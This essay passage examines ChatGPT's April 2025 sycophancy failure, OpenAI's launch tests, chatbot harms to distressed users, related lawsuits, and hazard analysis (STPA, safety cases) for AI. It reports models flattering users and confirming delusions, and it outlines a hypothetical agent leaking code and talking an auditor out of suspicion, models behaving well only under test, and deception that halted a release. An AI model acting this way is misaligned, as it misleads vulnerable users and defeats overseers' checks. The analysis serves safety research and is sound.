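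OpenAI handled this part of the operation fairly well. It was monitoring the launch, had a temporary fix ready in two days and could still run the old model. Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison compared the company's later explanation to a good report on a service outage.

The restored version was also sycophantic, however. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March, and Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This exposes a weakness in testing each update only against the one before. Each version can pass despite being slightly more flattering than the last, so sycophancy can build up over several updates.

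### Research that had not reached the launch process

OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's attitudes back, but that this work had not "become part of the deployment process". This is the most important finding of the episode, because almost everything else needed to catch the fault was already in place.

The Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had tested GPT-4 and other models for sycophancy, using free credits from OpenAI, and had published their test questions and code. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people at OpenAI had also begun working on sycophancy tests. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers had studied emotional use of ChatGPT, including in a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely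 people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, but it was a reason to be wary of choosing an update partly because people came back to it every day.

So OpenAI had research on sycophancy available but had not turned it into a condition for launch. That takes dull but necessary work, which a team can skip and still publish an excellent paper. Somebody has to choose the prompts, decide what score is too high, run the test on every candidate model and have the authority to reject one.

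Having a test is not enough by itself, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, yet Anthropic also made Claude 1.3, the model that wrongly admitted so many mistakes.

Alignment researchers did rather well in this case. They predicted the fault, measured it in products and, in the work by Williams and colleagues, warned about the kind of data that OpenAI went on to use. A milder criticism is that Sharma and colleagues called for training methods that go beyond unaided ratings by non-experts, but did not suggest what result should stop a company from releasing a model. That is a normal way to end a research paper, but it left the next step to companies. The main responsibility lies with OpenAI, which decided what a model had to pass before launch.

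The episode was also an alignment failure under the ordinary definition of alignment, which is making a system act as its developers intend, and not only a problem of product quality. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The angrier *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts the episode as the first of three high-profile failures of alignment training at the company. A routine launch test might have caught the failure, which affected hundreds of millions of people.

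It is less certain how well such a test would have worked. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised the question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). OpenAI said the update not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The public tests mostly measured whether a model praised weak work or abandoned correct answers, so they could have caught the flattery and missed the rest. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the models' test scores but hardly changed their harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on those scores would have wrongly thought it had fixed the problem.

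### Whether sycophancy can now stop a launch

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
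- It would improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise was the most demanding because it would let a tester's doubts override good metrics. OpenAI's later documents show clear progress on measuring sycophancy but give much less information about whether a bad result would block a release.

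OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported results from a sycophancy test based on conversations like those in real use. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also filled a gap in its April process by measuring sycophancy during early A/B tests. It found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

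OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so if the same kind of grader produced the test results, the model may have learned to score well with that grader without becoming less sycophantic. Sycophancy also fell in real conversations, which makes it less likely that this explains all of the improvement. OpenAI also gave no sycophancy score above which it would have refused to launch. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, so its release doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held back a model that did worse.

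OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance, and built dedicated tests only after GPT-5 had launched. When OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied them retrospectively that October, the version from 15 August gave acceptable answers in 51% of deliberately difficult cases and an updated version in 98%. The tests found a problem worth fixing, but more than two months after the launch. In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, so the commercial measure that had favoured HH was still in use.

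OpenAI moved closer to keeping another of its promises in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty, personality and style. But a worse test score does not automatically stop a release, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, shows. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor on tests for gore and sexual content, and OpenAI launched it with additional protections. The card's main safety chapter reports no significant change in emotional reliance but gives no score for sycophancy.

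Four weeks later OpenAI replaced that model with a new version. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes one of the company's research leads as saying that the new version was less sycophantic, among other improvements. The May version may have met whatever standard OpenAI had and still left room for improvement, or OpenAI may have had no fixed standard.

By September 2026 OpenAI had launch-blocking tests for some kinds of behaviour, including those GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wide internal use. The alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) check, among other things, whether the model gets round restrictions or misreports its work, but the card's safety overview does not say whether sycophancy can block a model. Deception, which was on the May 2025 list, was one of the reasons OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra later in September 2026,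 so OpenAI has acted on at least that part of its promise.

Setting a pass mark for sycophancy is harder than setting one for false claims to have finished a task, because a good assistant should sometimes agree with its user and sometimes change its mind. Yao and colleagues offer one way to distinguish sycophancy from a sensible change of mind. They found that when a user objected and named another answer, most trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model responding sensibly to the objection would give up the loosely held ones more often, and a launch test could measure that difference.

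## Chatbots and users in mental distress

ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 could lead a user to lose money or be embarrassed. The same fault is more serious when the user believes that strangers are following them or is thinking about suicide, because an assistant that agrees too readily may agree with those thoughts. Families have since sued OpenAI, Google and the start-up Character.AI over deaths and breakdowns. The charge that alignment research undervalued operational and sociotechnical safety work is most serious here, because if researchers neglected this subject, people may have died partly as a result.

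### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress each week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage is a large number of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
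| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, but the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when an event is rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand, the count would give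 0.066%, close to the true rate only because the false alarms nearly cancel out the missed cases. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't correct the published numbers.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some people in any group of 800 million will be in crisis in a given week. But roughly a million people at risk of suicide message it every week, so it needs to respond well, whatever caused the risk.

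### What the studies show about cause

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies done for OpenAI and MIT, which focused on ChatGPT's voice mode. In the first, the researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. In the second, the month-long randomised trial mentioned in the last section, they assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT.

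A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In the trial, the effect of voice conversations depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used ChatGPT in total.

Because Phang and colleagues assigned the settings at random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the settings' effects. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. It also didn't settle whether heavy use causes harm, since participants largely decided how much to use ChatGPT. And the trial was far too small to detect the worst harms. If its participants resembled ordinary users, OpenAI's rates imply that in a given week fewer than one would show signs of psychosis or mania, and one or two would show signs of suicidal planning.

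Anthropic's study covered far more conversations but had no random assignment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for these things to happen. The analysis had four steps:

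1. A small Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model graded the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also graded four conditions that might make this likelier: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or regretted an action.
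4. Software grouped and summarised similar conversations, so that the researchers could see patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The last two figures are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

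The usual mechanism was sycophancy, and Claude rarely invented claims outright. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of coordinated surveillance, and users built larger theories on each confirmation. Most conversations that distorted beliefs got worse as they went on. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

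Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged something against their own values. Training a model on such ratings will therefore reward some of the most damaging conversations, because the users in them don't know that anything has gone wrong.

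They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training much like the reward model in RLHF. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Standard preference training therefore seems unlikely to eliminate such answers by itself.

None of this shows how much harm Claude caused. Among the conversations that users rated, the share that were worrying rose during 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and more vulnerable people may have begun to use or rate Claude. Nobody knows what the same users would have believed if they had talked to a friend, to another chatbot or to no one. The model's grades are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a case the model graded severe may be one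 a human would grade moderate. "Severe" distortion of beliefs also includes giving the user fabricated information, so not every severe case involves a delusion.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted people by their symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations mainly by how the assistant behaved.

### Lawsuits and laws

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, before OpenAI released that month's update to GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and therapist. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, or flagged them for human review, with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

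OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. Both sides could be right about the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still carry on talking each time.

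The Character.AI cases began earlier, in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with its chatbots. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

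Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. The company referred to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but it also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits are probably only part of the explanation.

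Cases against OpenAI have multiplied. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had brought together 13 cases, including the Raines'. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 in September, but 30 of those concerned OpenAI's alleged role in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

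A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, families can argue strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. The cases also share discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Discovery could reveal the logs and internal tests that outside researchers have been unable to get, though courts may keep much of this material sealed.

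Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar one in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also cite its failure to provide the computing power it had pledged for safety research, which the Superalignment team had complained about. *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported in November that Google faces a suit over allegations that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

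Legislators have mostly started with companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service, and allows injured users to sue. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. These rules make operational safety work compulsory, regardless of how much researchers value it.

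### Whose subject it was

Alignment researchers had studied sycophancy for years before many of them studied the people it could hurt most. Of the sycophancy research described earlier, only the experiments by Williams and colleagues came close to studying these people. Strauss and colleagues, in their count of papers, found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

That began to change in 2025. In August, the month the Raines sued, Tim Hua published a small study on LessWrong comparing how leading chatbots responded to nine users with worsening symptoms of psychosis, all played by one AI model. *Who's in Charge?* followed in January 2026. Its first author, Mrinank Sharma, had also led the 2024 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

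Sharma and colleagues connect the subject to "gradual disempowerment", a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI systems take over their roles. They argue that people working with AI assistants will compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the assisted teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the users' values less and less, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still nominally in charge. On this view, researchers concerned mainly with catastrophe have a reason to study how people use Claude to write messages to an ex-partner. The link is speculative, and harm to the person would be reason enough to study the subject without it. But it helps explain how the subject could appeal to researchers who had thought it was outside their field.

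There is a reasonable argument that alignment researchers should have left this problem to others. Unlike most of them, psychiatrists know how to talk to a person with delusions. Product teams have the logs and can change the product, while regulators can force a company to act. Soares's argument about scarce researchers also applies, since a company facing dozens of grieving families will pay people to work on this without the alignment community's help.

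That argument is weak on incentives. Companies did respond to lawsuits, but by then people had died, and before the lawsuits commercial signals could encourage harmful chatbot behavior. Users liked the conversations that distorted their beliefs, so a product team that followed its ratings would have had little reason to look for the fault. Alignment researchers, however, had been warning since 2021 that human approval could reward the wrong answers.

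Part of the problem was technical. Clinicians can define a good response to someone in crisis, but they can't explain why a model gives that response in the second message and not in the two-hundredth, or how to train a model on people's approval without teaching it to flatter them. Those are alignment questions even under a narrow definition. Answering them required alignment researchers to work with clinicians, which very few had done before 2025.

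### What earlier attention could have supplied

Long conversations are the clearest gap in testing. Most published sycophancy tests used one or two exchanges, while Claude's worst conversations in the Anthropic study often ran to dozens of exchanges. OpenAI has called long conversations "a particularly challenging setting", and in 2025 it built a new set of difficult ones based on real situations. It estimates that its October 2025 models were more than 95% reliable on them. Such a test required no new discovery. Hua's study used a chatbot to play the user, and OpenAI could have done the same when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

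More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with its October work by writing ideal answers, rating responses or commenting on its approach. OpenAI then compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory responses in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in responses clinicians judged undesirable, against GPT-4o | Satisfactory responses on a difficult automated test, August and October GPT-5 |
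|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings show the smallest gains of the three but are the most convincing, because people outside OpenAI judged the answers. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The automated results call for more caution because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad answers. If it chose them because earlier models had failed on them, almost any different model would have scored better.

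All three columns measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the user. A 65% fall also means that about a third of the unsatisfactory responses remained. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several of the plaintiffs, has sued over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after the update. His father alleges that ChatGPT led his son into conversations that presented death as freedom, and did not end them when he began to express suicidal thoughts. If that is accurate, the October improvements were not enough.

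Even so, the gains strongly support the critics. OpenAI released the improved version on 3 October, about seven weeks after the version it was compared with, though the work with clinicians had taken some months. Doctors, test cases and further training reduced the problem quickly, without a theoretical breakthrough. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, so future models should at least have a score for each.

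Even if a chatbot gives better answers, the company must still decide what to do when a user keeps returning to the subject of suicide. If ChatGPT really did direct Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, OpenAI needed a rule for responding to repeated warnings more than it needed a better way to detect the danger. The rule could have been to end the conversation, pass it to a trained person or contact a parent. Each option has drawbacks. A person who is cut off may have nobody else to talk to, and one who fears that the company will call the police may stop being honest. Somebody had to put this choice to clinicians and regulators, who are better placed than alignment researchers to make it.

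Companies also needed a way to hear about harm from people other than the user. Users can press the thumbs-down button when they regret sending a message that Claude wrote for them, but the button doesn't help when a user is convinced that Claude has uncovered a conspiracy. A relative or a doctor is more likely to notice that. A way for them to report it, with staff who could review the conversations and pass patterns on to the people training the model, might have revealed the problem before the lawsuits did. From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but that count won't show whether the referrals made anyone safer.

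## Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could reach a state that leads to harm. They try to think of safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and a way for relatives to report a dangerous conversation is a safeguard of this kind. Several critics of alignment research come from this tradition and think alignment researchers have either ignored it or borrowed from it badly.

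The version they cite most often comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and leading figure in system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and the organisation that runs it. Aerospace engineers created the discipline in the 1950s for American ballistic missiles, as Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that she became discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. Their methods dated from a time when machines had little or no software.

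### Accidents in which every part works

Those older methods split a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. This is reliable only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a chatbot has two filters, and each misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous answer in 10,000 will get past both. If they miss the same answers, one in 100 will.

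Accidents in which nothing has broken are a harder problem. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

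In another, less tragic example of theirs, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry service stopped while tow trucks removed them.

Somebody did make a mistake in both cases, and Leveson and Thomas blame the engineering process that produced the designs. But testing whether each part meets its requirements can't reveal a fault in the requirements. ChatGPT's April 2025 update likewise passed the tests that OpenAI required but still flattered its users.

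### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such accidents by treating safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would not accept, such as a death. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Each hazard gives them a constraint. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is a minimum distance.
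2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a program, a person or a whole department. Each has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls.
3. They take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe. The controller might not give it, might give it when it does harm, might give it at the wrong time, or might stop too soon or carry on too long.
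4. They write scenarios that explain why this could happen. Feedback may be missing, for example, or managers may have conflicting goals.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) applies these terms to the lander. Vibration in the legs produced false feedback, which led to a wrong process model (the craft has landed). The wrong model led to an unsafe instruction (engines off), even though the rule for turning off the engines was sensible.

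### A medical chatbot, worked through

An invented company offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. It runs on a general model from another developer. The worst loss is that a patient dies or suffers serious injury. Two hazards could lead to it:

- A patient is following advice that is unsafe for their condition.
- A patient with an emergency has no clear instruction to get urgent care.

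The second step is to draw the control structure, shown here as a table. It includes the company's release decision and its complaints channel, because both affect what advice patients get.

| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Update the underlying model | Usage figures |
| Release manager | Approve, delay or withdraw a version | Test scores and reports of serious incidents |
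| Engineers | Change the chatbot's instructions and filters | Error logs and alerts from the complaints team |
| Chatbot | Give advice or send the patient to urgent care | The patient's messages |
| Patient | Follow the advice, ignore it or complain | Their own symptoms |
| Complaints team | Alert the engineers or ask for a suspension | Complaint forms |

For the third step, the analysts put the four questions to every action. Three of the actions are enough to show the results.

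| Action | Not taken | Taken when harmful | Badly timed | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sends a patient to urgent care | A patient with signs of a stroke gets advice to rest | Patients with colds see the warning so often that they ignore it | The warning comes after ten questions about medical history | The chatbot drops the warning when the patient objects |
| Release manager approves a version | A corrected version waits while the faulty one stays in use | The new version misses dangerous combinations of medicines | Approval comes before doctors finish their review | Approval still stands after the supplier changes the model |
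| Complaints team alerts the engineers | Staff treat a report of injury as a refund request | Trivial alerts are so common that engineers stop reading them | Alerts go out once a week | Staff close the case after an apology, before anyone fixes the fault |

A chatbot that drops a warning because the patient objects is being sycophantic. The analysts would find that possibility even if they had never read the research on sycophancy, because one of their four questions is whether an action could stop too soon.

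The last step is to explain how such things could happen, such as why a careful manager might approve a version that misses dangerous combinations of medicines. One scenario begins with a woman telling the chatbot that she takes warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. Forty messages later she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. But to save money, the app sends the model only the latest 20 messages, so the model doesn't receive the one about warfarin. It gives an answer that would suit most adults, and she takes the tablets.

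The chatbot's filter looks only for signs of overdose and self-harm, so it lets the answer through. The release test had consisted of 2,000 questions about medicines, each with all the relevant facts in a single message. The chatbot got 97% right, above the pass mark of 95%. The woman's husband later tries to complain, but the form requires her login. Every part of the system has worked as its designers specified.

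The test score was also misleading. Suppose one in ten real questions about medicines comes late in a long conversation, and the chatbot gets only 60% of those right. Its accuracy in use is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%, which is below the pass mark. The release manager thinks the service is good enough and can't learn otherwise from the test or the complaints channel.

The analysts can now write requirements:

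- The app must send the patient's list of medicines with every question.
- The release test must include long conversations.
- Anyone must be able to complain without a login, and a doctor must read any report of injury within a day.
- Somebody on duty must have the authority to suspend advice about medicines without waiting for the release manager.

None of these requires a better model. A better-trained model might have asked the woman what else she was taking, so alignment research could also have prevented this injury. But it would not have helped her husband complain, and the company would still not have known about the next fault.

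### Attempts to apply STPA to frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside the company that built it and might leak the company's code. Other researchers had already sketched an argument for the safety of such a system, so the results could be compared with theirs.

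The threat model contained 18 hazards. Mylius focused on one of them, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and traced four unsafe actions to possible causes. Some causes were technical, such as a bug in the command that clears the agent's memory, combined with no check that the command worked. Others were organisational. In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay shutting the agent down because the research is urgent, and the security team has no authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that its suspicious work is harmless, and nobody reviews the auditor's decision.

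Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The earlier sketch did not spell out these causes, but it was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. A fairer comparison would have given a second team the same system and the same number of hours to brainstorm. The scenario about a delayed shutdown is still useful, because it concerns authority within the company and no test of the model would reveal it.

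Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues had a broader aim in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025). They wanted a common way to describe how people could lose control of AI, whether suddenly or over years. They took a simple system, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and asked how each part could go wrong. From this they produced a table of prompts that a safety team can apply to its own product.

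Many entries, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, were already familiar to alignment researchers. The entries about the human controller are less familiar:

- Managers know they should shut a system down, but their business depends on it.
- A company relaxes its safeguards after a quiet period, although it may only have been lucky.
- People trust a weak AI with work it can't do.

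Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. They found it easy to apply, but they had designed it themselves and the agency was fictional. They acknowledge that they covered only the period when a system is in use, and that they left out systems with several interacting AI agents, AI that improves itself, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. They also note that they didn't compare STPA with other methods, and that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find every hazard. They leave open whether STPA would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could work, the analysis might at least show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

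### Safety cases and what they leave out

Alignment researchers have enthusiastically borrowed one idea from safety engineering, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

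Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that "alignment safety cases" lack much of the practice that the name refers to in safety engineering. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the last aircraft leaves service. Alignment safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and the evidence that it is safe is that tests haven't found anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

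They acknowledge that some alignment researchers discuss earlier stages of development. Alignment researchers also have a better reason to rely on tests than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft designer knows from physics and long experience which choices make a wing stronger. Nobody knows nearly as well which training choices make a model honest, so the argument that a model is safe has to rely more on tests.

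The criticism is stronger on record-keeping. Safety engineers keep a hazard log of each known hazard and who is dealing with it. Some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay to reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues briefly mention that a company using human feedback might choose to accept a higher risk of sycophancy. If OpenAI had required someone to sign for that risk in April 2025, that person would have had a reason to ask what the uneasy testers had noticed.

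Their advice is less convincing for extreme risks. Engineers usually calculate risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. As Feakins and colleagues point out, if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk. They turn to a British rule under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no finite cost is too high for reducing an infinite risk, so the company could never stop. Applying the rule would first require putting a finite value on catastrophe, and people who disagree about AI would also disagree about that value.

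Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the more basic objection that alignment is the wrong concept. A system's requirements describe what people want it to do, so making it do what people want just means meeting its requirements. Safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not change lanes if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

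This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a model's obedience as proof of safety. It works less well against researchers who define alignment by values such as not harming others. Khlaaf replies that even well-meant specifications have unforeseen effects, so a company still needs a separate risk assessment. The medical chatbot example supports this reply, since nobody at the hypothetical company wanted to hurt the patient. But a system that doesn't do what its makers intend can also be a hazard, as the GPT-4o update was, so safety engineers still need alignment research.

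### Lessons from earlier disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines what organisations did before well-known disasters. Its title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper identifies six "unlearned lessons" and argues that AI companies are repeating the same mistakes.

| Lesson | Some of the earlier cases | What they see in AI |
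|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies race to release new models |
| People hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
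| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters instead of governing the whole system |
| Responsibility moves down to operators | Air France 447, Chernobyl | Companies expect the user to catch errors |

Before the Chernobyl accident, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues expect that if a chatbot recommends a drug that a patient shouldn't take, people will blame the nurse whose job was to check the recommendation.

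These comparisons suggest where to look for trouble, but they can't show how likely a disaster is. The table omits the many organisations that rush their work and hide bad news without causing a disaster. Chernobyl fits three of the six lessons, which may mean only that any disaster will fit many lessons if studied closely enough. The claim that safety reviewers can't veto a release is also less true of OpenAI since it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

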